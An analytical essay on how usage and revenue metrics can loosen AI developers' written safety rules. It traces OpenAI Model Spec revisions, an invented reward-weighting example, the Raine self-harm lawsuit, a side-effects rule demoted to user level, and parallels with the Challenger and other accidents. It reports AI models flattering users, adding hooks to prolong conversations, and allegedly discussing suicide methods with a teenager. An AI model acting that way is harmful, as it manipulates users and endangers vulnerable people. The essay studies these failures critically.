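# How commercial metrics erode written safety policies inside AI developers

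## The written rules and the commercial numbers

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, write rules for how their models should behave and for what the company will do if a model becomes dangerous. They also base decisions on commercial numbers, including how many people use the product, how many come back and how much they pay. The rules and the numbers can conflict. For example, a chatbot that refuses a request or lets a conversation end may lose a user to a rival's chatbot that does neither. Policy erosion is the loosening of a safety rule because of commercial pressure, without new evidence about harm to justify it. A related term, practice drift, means a widening gap between a rule whose wording stays the same and what people or models do.

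### The documents

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave, which the developer uses as a target in training and testing. OpenAI released a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. It intended the document as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who teach its models from human feedback (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024).

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root-level rules rank highest, and neither users nor business customers can override them. Guidelines rank lowest, and the model may set one aside when the context implies that it should. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. One root-level rule, under the heading "No other objectives", forbids the model to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI. In the spec's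 example, a user on the free plan who is short of cash is curious about upgrading. A compliant answer compares the plans and adds that the free one may be enough, while urging the user to upgrade breaks the rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the same section as a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

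OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. *Model Release Notes* (OpenAI, 2026) records an August 2026 update that clarified, among other things, how the model should relate to teenagers. A larger rewrite followed on October 29, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented as a reorganization around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the highest commitments unchanged and the ranking of authority fundamentally the same. One rule, the duty to control the side effects of the model's actions, moved down from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

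A frontier safety framework covers catastrophic risk, while a model specification covers everyday conduct. It sets out a developer's capability thresholds, which are dangerous things a model might become able to do, and the safeguards each one requires. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently" minimized the risk, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever decides on the launch. The research group METR, which introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. Nine had included conditions for halting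 deployment, and eight for halting development.

Usage policies bind the customer, not the model. In a shoplifting example from OpenAI's 2024 draft, the model should refuse to give tips on getting away with theft but should explain common methods to a shopkeeper trying to spot them. If someone uses that explanation to steal, OpenAI considers it human misuse, which falls under the usage policies, and may act against the account.

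Developers also keep internal content standards, which can be far more detailed than anything they publish. At Meta, staff and contractors used a document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" to judge which chatbot answers were acceptable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to an August 2025 Reuters investigation carried by Global News. Some passages allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A launch checklist, which lists the tests a new model goes through before release, is also internal.

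### How a sentence reaches a model

Engineers train a language model until its answers mostly fit a rule, rather than programming the rule in as they would a cash machine's withdrawal limit. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text, and fine-tunes it on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. So a rule can first reach the model as a set of answers that follow it.

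In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The scores come from reward signals, which at OpenAI separately measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The company chooses how much weight each signal gets, which shapes how the model behaves. Following the Model Spec is therefore one of several things that raise an answer's score, and user approval is another.

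Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs it through fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced model designers also talk to it, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch, but in the spring of 2025 these dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to stop a release. The company then runs a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and their behavior is compared with that of other users. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April 2025, an update that made GPT-4o more flattering got through these checks. OpenAI then promised to let bad behavior block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

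Models also depart from the written specification for ordinary reasons. OpenAI aims to write its specification up to three months ahead of what its models do, training never covers every situation, and a model can learn to give the right answer in training for an unintended reason. Outside researchers criticized developers in *SpecEval* (2025) for promising that their models will comply with the specification while significant gaps remain, and criticized OpenAI for disclosing little about how it evaluates behavior after the GPT-4o episode. In March 2026 the company partly addressed this criticism by publishing a set of tests that covers as many statements in the Model Spec as possible. In October it still conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

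### The numbers and the people who watch them

A commercial metric is a number managers use to run the business. Developers do not publish who tracks which metric. Much of what is publicly known about this at OpenAI comes from a November 2025 New York Times investigation, which other outlets reprinted or summarized.

The basic commercial number for a chatbot is the return rate, the share of users who come back within a day or a week. According to The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company tracks returns because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is a fair point about most tools, but a person who returns out of loneliness or compulsion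 raises the rate as much as one who returns because the last answer fixed a spreadsheet.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, saying the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had seen. In the same message, he wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and he linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes this account, which relies on four employees with access to the company's internal messages.

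Researchers who train the model can use thumbs-up ratings as a reward signal, and the people who decide on a launch see the same ratings in the A/B results, next to usage figures. Complaints about refusals would normally go to product managers, but they can also come from top executives. According to a Reuters report relayed by Common Dreams, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, scolded product managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and disliked that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. The account comes from two unnamed people, and Meta did not comment on it.

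Finance staff and senior executives are responsible for revenue. They also follow rivals' release dates most closely, because they can move a launch in response. For ChatGPT, revenue and usage are hard to separate. According to the Times investigation, turning the product into a lucrative business means continually increasing how many people use and pay for it.

### One rule from draft to launch

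Suppose a developer wants to add this rule to its specification: when a user signals that the conversation is over, the assistant says goodbye and offers no reason to stay. The rule and the figures that follow are invented, but the stages are those OpenAI has described.

A commercial metric can influence a rule while it is still being drafted. At OpenAI, any employee may comment on the specification or propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the result. A product manager responsible for the return rate might ask for an exception, such as "unless the user would benefit from a suggestion", or ask to make the rule a guideline, which the model can set aside when the context hints that it should. Either request could be reasonable, since some people do want the suggestion.

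Next, staff write example answers. For example, a user says thanks and mentions going to bed before a job interview. The compliant reply wishes the user luck, while the violating reply offers, before the user goes, three questions that trip up most candidates. If staff choose ideal answers partly by how well users rated similar ones, violating replies can end up in the training set.

Suppose that in the reward stage, an answer's total score is its score for obeying the rule plus half its score on each signal of user approval. For simplicity, each reply scores the same on every approval signal. The plain goodbye gets 1.0 for obeying the rule and 0.4 on each approval signal, while the reply with the hook gets 0.2 and 0.9. The team starts with thumbs ratings as its only approval signal, then adds side-by-side preferences, then whether the user sent another message, then whether the user came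 back the next day.

| Approval signals in use | Plain goodbye | Reply with a hook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

Each new signal reduces the plain goodbye's lead by a quarter of a point. When the fourth is added, training starts to favor the hook, even though nobody has edited the rule or lowered its weight. OpenAI similarly said that the changes in its GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal.

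Testing could catch the problem if somebody has written a test that covers goodbyes and decided that failing it blocks the launch. Developers have less time to write that test when they are trying to match a rival's release date.

The A/B test then brings the return rate directly into the launch decision. Suppose the team has repaired the rewards and the new model says goodbye as the rule requires. Its users send fewer messages late at night, and slightly fewer of them return the next day. The rule was meant to reduce those messages, but on a dashboard the drop looks the same as one caused by a worse product. The executive who decides on the launch has to tell the two apart, perhaps in the week when a competitor ships.

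If the company launches the model with the hook after all, the model's behavior conflicts with the written rule. OpenAI treats such a mismatch as a serious bug and fixes it by adjusting either the behavior or the Model Spec. Either fix can be right, because the written rule may be a bad one. But rewriting a sentence is cheaper than retraining a model and does not lower the return rate, so commercial metrics can again influence the company's decision, this time in favor of changing the rule.

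### What outsiders can read

Developers choose whether to publish their model specifications. OpenAI placed its Model Spec in the public domain in February 2025 and keeps dated versions online, so anyone can compare them, though it warns that the public version may leave out details. Usage policies are public because customers have to know what they may do. In California, Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write a frontier safety framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it.

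The internal documents tend to become public through leaks or after something goes wrong. Meta's content standards, which ran to more than 200 pages, were leaked, and employees told reporters about the "Code Orange" memo. OpenAI described its launch checks voluntarily, but only after a release had gone wrong. In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, the programmer Simon Willison found Meta's decision to keep its rules confidential understandable but frustrating, because such documents are some of the best descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave.

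Lawsuits and official inquiries are the other way to get evidence from inside a company, since a court or a legislature can demand internal papers. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, US senator Josh Hawley (2025) asked Meta for every draft, marked-up copy and final version of its content standards, along with its refusal policies, its instructions to evaluators and its list of known gaps and exceptions. A complete set of drafts would let an outsider see who loosened which sentence and when. It would not establish what happened in training. That would also require the weights on the reward signals, and OpenAI's 2025 account named several of its signals but gave no weights.

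## When a change to a rule counts as erosion

Developers often have good reasons to loosen a rule. A rule that is too strict makes the model refuse people who mean no harm. A loosening counts as policy erosion only when it reduces protection against some harm, no new evidence shows that the protection was unnecessary, and a commercial reason helped cause the change.

### The three conditions

A rule change erodes protection when it allows a model to do something risky that it was not previously allowed to do, or when it lets more people switch off a safeguard. The wording alone is a poor guide to whether this has happened. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the top level of authority in its Model Spec from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above OpenAI's system messages, the instructions that the company adds to conversations. Those messages had previously had the same authority as the top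 level. The new name changed nothing by itself, but the new ranking made the top rules harder to override.

The second condition separates erosion from justified revision. Relevant evidence could be a count of the harmless requests that the old rule blocked, a trial in which the looser rule caused no extra harm, or advice from clinicians. Under the Model Spec of February 12 (OpenAI, 2025), a model commits a violation if it refuses to give out a mayor's office phone number, but it must still withhold the mayor's personal number. A developer whose model refuses both requests can fix the first refusal without exposing private information.

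The third condition requires that the commercial reason influenced the decision. A commercial benefit alone is not enough, because a chatbot that refuses less will nearly always please more users, so almost any loosening benefits the company in some way. One stated principle of the February 2025 text, for example, is to maximize users' autonomy. An employee who loosened a rule because they believed in that principle, without looking at evidence of harm, might have made a bad decision, but it would not be policy erosion.

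A rule change can also have mixed motives. After the first draft of the Model Spec, many users and developers told OpenAI that they wanted a "grown-up mode", and by February 2025 the company was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate contexts. Such requests are evidence that adults find a refusal unnecessary, but they also help predict demand. They provide little evidence of whether the change would hurt anyone, so on their own they can't show whether the second condition is met.

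Practice drift, in which a model gives answers that its written rule forbids, is a separate problem from erosion of the rule. The developer needs to fix the training or the tests, and a stricter rule may do nothing. Critics can easily confuse the two problems because the harm to the user is the same.

### Three tests and their weaknesses

One test for a commercial cause is whether the developer would have made the change if the metric had stayed the same. Suppose the return rate falls in March and the company softens a rule in April. If the drafting team had already planned the same edit in January, the fall probably did not cause it.

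Nobody can rerun April with the metric unchanged, and the people involved may misremember or hide their reasons. The test also fails when two reasons are each sufficient. If a belief in user freedom and a usage target would each have produced the edit, it would have happened even if the metric hadn't changed, and the test would wrongly rule out the metric's influence. A target can also shape policy even if the target itself never changes, because staff who know that their company wants more returning users may stop proposing rules that would drive users away.

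The next test is whether equally strong evidence in the other direction would have tightened the rule. A developer that drops a warning because a two-week trial showed no rise in complaints should be willing to restore the warning if a similar trial later shows a rise. If the developer instead demands a year of data and an outside review, it is requiring stronger evidence to tighten the rule than it required to loosen it.

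"Equally strong" is hard to define, since a thousand complaints about refusals and one death can't be measured on the same scale. Where the harm is severe, a careful developer should need less evidence to tighten a rule than to loosen it, so the test should flag only a bias toward loosening. The test works best on a long run of decisions, because a single decision reveals little.

The last test is whether the developer would have approved the whole sequence of changes in one step. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5 of every 1,000 risky questions, and reviewers accept any edit that adds no more than 2 to that number. After six such edits, the number can reach 17, more than three times where it started. Reviewers can see the total increase by comparing every later version with the same early version, used as a fixed baseline.

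But developers also learn in small steps. A team in 2022 might have rejected a rule that three years of experience later justified, so the fair question is whether someone with today's evidence would approve the whole change. The result also depends on the starting point, because a large change to a bad rule may be an improvement. The test can show only that small changes have added up to a looser rule, not what caused them.

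### OpenAI's guidance on self-harm, 2022 to 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT that included his thoughts of self-harm. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in October, alleges that OpenAI twice weakened its rules on self-harm before Adam's death to increase engagement. The rules are public, so anyone can check what changed.

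| | 2022 guidelines | May 2024 Model Spec | February 2025 Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instruction | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | "Must not encourage or enable self-harm" | The same words |
| Where it stands | Inappropriate content | Information hazards | Risky situations |
| Can users or developers override it? | Not stated | No | No |
| If a user is in distress | No instruction in the passage at issue | Listen, encourage the user to seek support, do not change or quit the conversation | Listen, gently encourage support when appropriate, never change or quit the conversation |
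| Can users or developers override that? | | Yes | Yes |

The passage that the Raines reproduce from the 2022 guidelines covers requests for certain kinds of content, so it does not apply when a person only confides that life feels hopeless. The Raines read the guidelines more broadly, as a ban on any discussion of suicide or self-harm. The passage was stricter than its successors in one respect, because it covered content that merely depicts self-harm, such as a scene in a novel.

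In May 2024, OpenAI divided its self-harm policy into a rule and a default. The rule banned encouraging or enabling self-harm, and neither users nor developers could override it. The default, which they could override, advised listening, offering crisis resources and staying in the conversation. It also referred readers back to the ban.

The Raines say the February 2025 revision removed self-harm from the list of disallowed content, and they are right about the list. A new section called "Do not generate disallowed content" covered sexual content involving minors, information hazards and erotica, among other things, but did not include the self-harm ban. OpenAI moved the ban to a section called "Take extra care in risky situations", where it kept its wording, its place at the top level of authority, and an example in which the model refuses a request for methods. OpenAI also added a duty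 to always advise seeking immediate help if the user is in imminent danger.

The plaintiffs' *News Alert* (2025) describes this change as a downgrade of the ban to an instruction to "take care", which misstates the text. The plaintiffs are more careful in their complaint, where they concede that the ban remained and argue that OpenAI knew it did not work.

The move tightened the rule in one respect that neither side has stressed. Under the 2024 draft, the model was never to refuse to translate, summarize or otherwise transform text that a user supplied, and this exception overrode the rules above it, including the self-harm ban. The 2025 version limited the exception to "restricted" and "sensitive" content. The self-harm ban was now outside both categories, so the exception no longer applied to it.

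Another change had the opposite effect. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the old rules were outside the ranking of instructions, while the new ranking included them, so anyone who could write at the platform level could change them. In practice this was OpenAI, which could change them through its system messages until September, when it raised the top level of the ranking above those messages.

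The guidance for users in distress loosened slightly. In 2024 the model was supposed to encourage users to seek support, and in 2025 to "gently encourage" them to consider it "when appropriate". The instruction that the model "should not" change or quit the conversation became "never".

The Raines call the combination contradictory because the model had to keep talking about self-harm without encouraging it. The written rules resolve the conflict by giving the ban on encouraging self-harm higher authority than the advice to stay in the conversation. But if most of the scoring in training rewards continuing a painful conversation, the model could learn that habit better than the rarer exception.

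#### Does ending the conversation help?

What helps a person in crisis determines whether the instruction to stay in the conversation reduced protection. Standard advice for friends and family, such as the US National Institute of Mental Health's, is to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, be there and listen, help keep the person safe, connect them with help and follow up afterward. A bare "I can't answer that" does none of this. By this advice, replacing the refusal with listening and crisis resources looks like a justified revision.

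The same advice does not support a conversation that never leads to another person. It is meant for people, who can come to the door or phone the next day. A chatbot that keeps listening may take the place of someone who could. The Raines argue that the safest response was sometimes to end the exchange and direct their son to real help, but a rule worded as "never" prohibits ending it. The wording "Do not leave abruptly, and bring in a person when the danger rises" would have avoided a cold refusal and still allowed the chatbot to end the conversation.

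#### Broken rules and changed rules

Much of what the Raines describe would have violated every version of the written policy. They allege that ChatGPT had begun discussing suicide methods by January 2025, a month before the revision they call the second weakening. The May 2024 ban on enabling self-harm already applied then, so those answers suggest practice drift.

Test results that the Raines cite from a later OpenAI report support the same conclusion. OpenAI appears to have tested GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, mostly with single questions, and on those it handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time. When OpenAI tested it under the same written rule in conversations with several turns, it did so 73.5% of the time.

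The complaint also quotes a post from the day of the first suit in which OpenAI conceded that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) quotes the same post as saying that the company's "top priority" is making sure ChatGPT does not make a hard moment worse. OpenAI listed planned improvements, including better content blocking and easier access to emergency services. In court, the company has denied causing the death and argued that it resulted from misuse of ChatGPT.

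The Raines cite usage figures to link the changed rules to the harm. Their son spent less than an hour a day with ChatGPT in December 2024 and nearly four hours by March 2025. According to the News Alert, the share of his messages with self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 17% in April. These figures are alarming and a reason to ask why nobody intervened, but they are weak evidence that the February revision contributed, because a teenager whose condition is worsening may use the product more and write about self-harm more often even under an unchanged rule.

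It is also unclear how much the texts influenced the model. In May 2024, OpenAI had not yet used the Model Spec as then written for training, though it had based parts of the document on instructions already used in training. In February 2025, it said its models still did not fully reflect the text.

#### Applying the tests

It is unclear whether OpenAI would have made the changes if usage had stayed flat. The Raines point out that the company published the first Model Spec five days before it launched GPT-4o in competition with Google, and they allege that it cut safety testing short to meet the launch date. This is evidence of pressure, but in their paragraphs on the two revisions they quote no internal message that links either one to a usage number. Concern for distressed users would explain the instruction to stay just as well.

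The evidence test gives a mixed result. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the self-harm section of its guidance to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a top-level section that discourages emotional reliance on the model. In December it added principles for teenagers, which tell the model to refuse to take part in self-harm and to encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. These changes show that evidence could lead OpenAI to make its rules more cautious, but by then the evidence included a death and a lawsuit. OpenAI gave no reason in either the 2024 or the 2025 text for telling the model not to quit a conversation, so outsiders cannot compare how much evidence it required for that instruction with how much it required for the later tightening.

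A reviewer who compared the 2022 passage directly with the February 2025 text would see a flat refusal replaced by a ban, a duty to listen and a duty to point to help. Given the clinical advice, the reviewer could reasonably approve most of the change but should object to the word "never". Clinical advice supports that part of the change least, and it is also the part most likely to lengthen conversations. It is therefore the best candidate for erosion in the sequence, but the public evidence does not establish a commercial cause.

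A court may eventually find out more. On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court ordered the Raines' suit to be coordinated with similar ones. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and reports that Murphy paused them until a trial judge took over.

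By July the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the judge was still planning how to proceed. The litigation could last for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Even a verdict for the Raines might not settle whether OpenAI's change counts as erosion, because only some of their claims, such as the newer allegation of intentional misconduct, depend on why OpenAI changed a sentence, while others, such as defective design, do not.

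### Side effects in the October 2026 Model Spec

In the second case, no one was harmed and the change is much better documented. A model acting on a user's behalf can cause side effects, meaning consequences the user did not ask for. For example, a model asked to free up disk space might delete a folder that a colleague still needs. In September 2025, after releasing an agent that could take actions online, OpenAI added a principle called "Control and communicate side effects", which directed the model to prefer reversible actions, keep disruption small and disclose anything it could not undo.

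The principle "Control and communicate side effects" was at root level until the rewrite of October 29, 2026, which made it "a user-level principle," according to the changelog. Under the ranking that OpenAI has used since 2025, this lets users, as well as developers who build products on the model, override the principle.

The move reduced protection on paper, but how much it did so in practice is less clear. Mowshowitz reports an assessment from Claude Opus, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, that the move changes nothing functional given what users could already do, but he still regrets it. The assessment is plausible for effects on the user's own property. A root-level rule against disruption gives little wanted protection to someone who knowingly asks to permanently delete their own files.

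However, side effects often fall on someone else. The colleague with the shared folder has not agreed to them, and the user cannot agree on the colleague's behalf. Other parts of the Spec may still protect the colleague, since minimizing harm is one of its five values and the model is supposed to account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions. But the user or the developer can now switch off the specific duty to control side effects.

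The same revision also tightened some rules. A new root-level rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Another rule bars the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. A model that follows both rules is less likely to cause damage by mistake, but neither rule restores the protection for a third party whose interests a user has knowingly waived.

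The tests settle little here. OpenAI could have moved the principle because the model still hesitated when users gave clear permission, or because product managers wanted agents that finish tasks with fewer interruptions. The changelog entry would be the same in either case. OpenAI said the revision as a whole was needed because capable models must exercise good judgment where their instructions run out, but that does not explain why users should be able to waive this duty. As for even treatment, the new root-level rule suggests that OpenAI was willing to add restrictions as well as remove them. The principle moved in a single step, so there is no series of changes to add up.

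The public record therefore supports calling this a disclosed loosening of uncertain size. It does not support calling it erosion, because there is no evidence of a commercial cause. The change was also not a silent revision, meaning a material change that the developer's own account leaves out, because the changelog disclosed it.

A disclosed change can still be described imprecisely. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) repeats OpenAI's summary that the update adjusts some default behaviors and retires much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz found that the retired material included a section called "Love humanity", and objected that this was never a matter of style. Describing such material as style guidance makes it easy for readers to skip a change they might have wanted to discuss.

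### What would show the cause

Someone could object that the definition is useless in practice because outsiders can see how the text changed but rarely why. A critic can almost never prove the third condition, which a company can always deny.

It is more useful to reserve "erosion" for loosening driven by a commercial metric, and to report whether protection fell separately from why it fell. Calling every unexplained loosening erosion would make the term easier to apply, but it would group together failures that need different remedies. If a usage target drove the change, the remedy is to keep the people responsible for the target out of the decision. If a sincere but mistaken belief drove it, that separation would not help, and the company needs better evidence about harm. Anyone with both versions of the rule can check whether protection fell, but only the developer can explain why. Until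 records show the cause, the change should be classed as an unexplained loosening.

The best evidence of erosion would be dated drafts and the accompanying messages. A request to soften a rule because refusals were driving users away would be close to decisive. So would a launch review that gave the expected effect on daily users as the reason for an edit, or a safety objection that an executive overruled to protect a release date. OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo is weaker evidence because published accounts of it do not mention any later rule change.

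Without such documents, a researcher could still look for a pattern across many revisions by comparing rules that reduce usage, such as limits on long emotional conversations, with rules that hardly affect it. If a developer loosened the first group more often on similar evidence, and did so mostly after its commercial metrics fell, a commercial cause would be likely. However, rules that reduce usage also tend to generate the most complaints about needless refusals, so the developer may have better grounds for loosening them.

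Records can also clear a developer. For the self-harm guidance, the most helpful document would be advice from clinicians, dated before May 2024, that the model should stay in the conversation. For side effects, it would be a log of cases in which users had given informed permission and the model still refused to act. Evidence that OpenAI kept either change after learning that it reduced usage would count strongly against a commercial motive. The Raines' lawyers can ask a court to order OpenAI to produce any such advice from clinicians, and OpenAI could publish a log of refusals at any time.

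## Normalization of deviance: how repeated success loosens a standard

A safety standard can loosen without anyone intending it. People depart from the standard once, nothing bad happens, and the next departure seems less risky. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this normalization of deviance after studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, with popularizing the idea. If the same process occurs inside AI developers, a rule could weaken because the last looser version caused no visible trouble, even if no one was watching a commercial metric.

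### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. At the joints between segments, putty and two rubber O-rings kept the hot gas inside, with the second ring as a backup for the first. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, so the acceptable amount of damage was in effect zero.

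A 1977 test had already shown that the joint opened under pressure, although the designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause significant problems, and the design stayed the same.

In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned this at the top-level review before the third flight, which had no ring damage. In 1982, tests convinced managers at Marshall that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint from "1R", for a part whose failure could kill the crew but which had a backup, to "1", for such a part without a reliable backup. NASA required a backup, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week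 before the next launch. Two NASA managers told the commission that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed the waiver denied it.

Gas damaged the rings again on the tenth flight, in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Reviewers accepted this margin of about 5% and approved the next flight with "some O-ring erosion" expected. From then on, engineers could judge a damaged ring against a permitted amount of damage instead of the original design.

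One of NASA's safety checks was making the damage more common. Before launch, technicians pumped air into each joint to check that it sealed, and the air could blow holes in the putty that later channeled hot gas onto a ring. In the first nine flights, when the test pressure was lower, only one joint between booster segments had a problem. After NASA raised the pressure, more than half of the missions had problems. Engineers knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because it tested the seal more reliably.

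In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, inspectors found that gas had passed a primary ring and heated the backup behind it. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". That April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, which assumed that the ring would seal. Engineers blamed a leak check done at too low a pressure and raised the pressure for that joint too. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later pointed out that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the other joints was also suspect.

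Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, responded with a "launch constraint", a formal hold on flying until engineers had resolved the problem or shown why it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. At Challenger's last launch, the O-rings were at about 31 °F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, and a joint in the right booster failed.

### Following the rules while the rules moved

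In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that managers and engineers were convinced they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed NASA's procedures. They calculated a limit, tested it, presented it to reviewers and obtained waivers. They accepted more damage over time while following these procedures, so "deviance" here does not mean rule-breaking, as outsiders tend to assume.

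Vaughan explains this partly by the way the warnings arrived. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. As damage became frequent, it became routine, and engineers took the pattern as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted. Many other shuttle parts also had anomalies on every mission, so a scorched ring did not stand out as it does in an accident report.

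Schedule and budget pressures also loosened the standard. NASA grounded the shuttle to repair obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but did not make time to fully analyze an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Vaughan said in an interview with Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

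The commission put more weight on poor judgment. It concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time", which Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared to Russian roulette. It also found that, against the rules, Mulloy's launch constraint was not reported to the next level of management. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the unsolved O-ring problem in its tracking system. Brian Russell, the engineer who recommended this, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it."

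Vaughan's account therefore fits the engineering decisions better than it fits the reporting. The engineering decisions are the harder problem for anyone who reviews safety policies, because an auditor who checked only whether staff had obtained the right approvals would have missed that the limit had moved.

The pattern recurred at NASA. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. Foam had damaged the shuttle's heat tiles since its first flight, and engineers had treated this as a maintenance matter. The official investigation found few differences between the organizational causes of the Columbia and Challenger accidents. This finding is not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, since Vaughan worked on the investigation's staff.

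### Drift from cost and effort

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how work can drift toward danger without anyone reasoning from past success. In his model, people have some freedom in how they do a job, within three boundaries beyond which the organization fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push staff away from the economic boundary by demanding efficiency, sometimes through a numerical target such as a hospital's waiting time. Staff move away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to move the work toward the safety boundary.

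Backup safeguards make it hard to notice that a standard is loosening. Suppose a plant has ten dangerous situations a year and three independent safeguards, each of which misses one situation in ten. The plant can expect one accident every hundred years. If staff stop using one safeguard, they save time immediately. They can now expect one accident every ten years, but the next year will still pass without an accident about 90% of the time.

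Rasmussen used the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge to show how such savings combine. Different people made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, the sailing schedule and the docking procedure, and each tried to work cheaply or quickly. None of them could easily see how their decision depended on the others. A safety campaign can counter these pressures, but Rasmussen thought the effect lasted only as long as the campaign.

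The model explains why drift might be common, but the evidence for it comes largely from accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Organizations that moved toward the boundary and stopped in time don't appear in accident reports, so these cases can't show how often drift leads to disaster.

Scott Snook described a related process in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of how two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Over about three years, the units involved had adapted the written procedures to their own daily work. The adaptations did little harm while the units worked mostly apart. When the units suddenly had to coordinate, each assumed the others were following the original rules. Snook used the term "practical drift" for this slow separation of local practice from written procedure.

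Snook's case is an example of practice drift, so only observing people at work would have shown the change. NASA changed its limit on paper, through calculations and waivers, so comparing successive documents would reveal the change.

### What hospital studies measured

John Banja applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals in 2010. *Adverse Moral Selection* summarizes his account as saying that staff can seriously depart from standards for years, until they no longer see the departures as wrong, and that they usually do so under performance pressure and rarely from malice. René Amalberti and colleagues adapted Rasmussen's model to medicine in 2006. In their version, staff move from following the written rules to departures that colleagues and managers tolerate, and a few go on to departures that even their colleagues would condemn.

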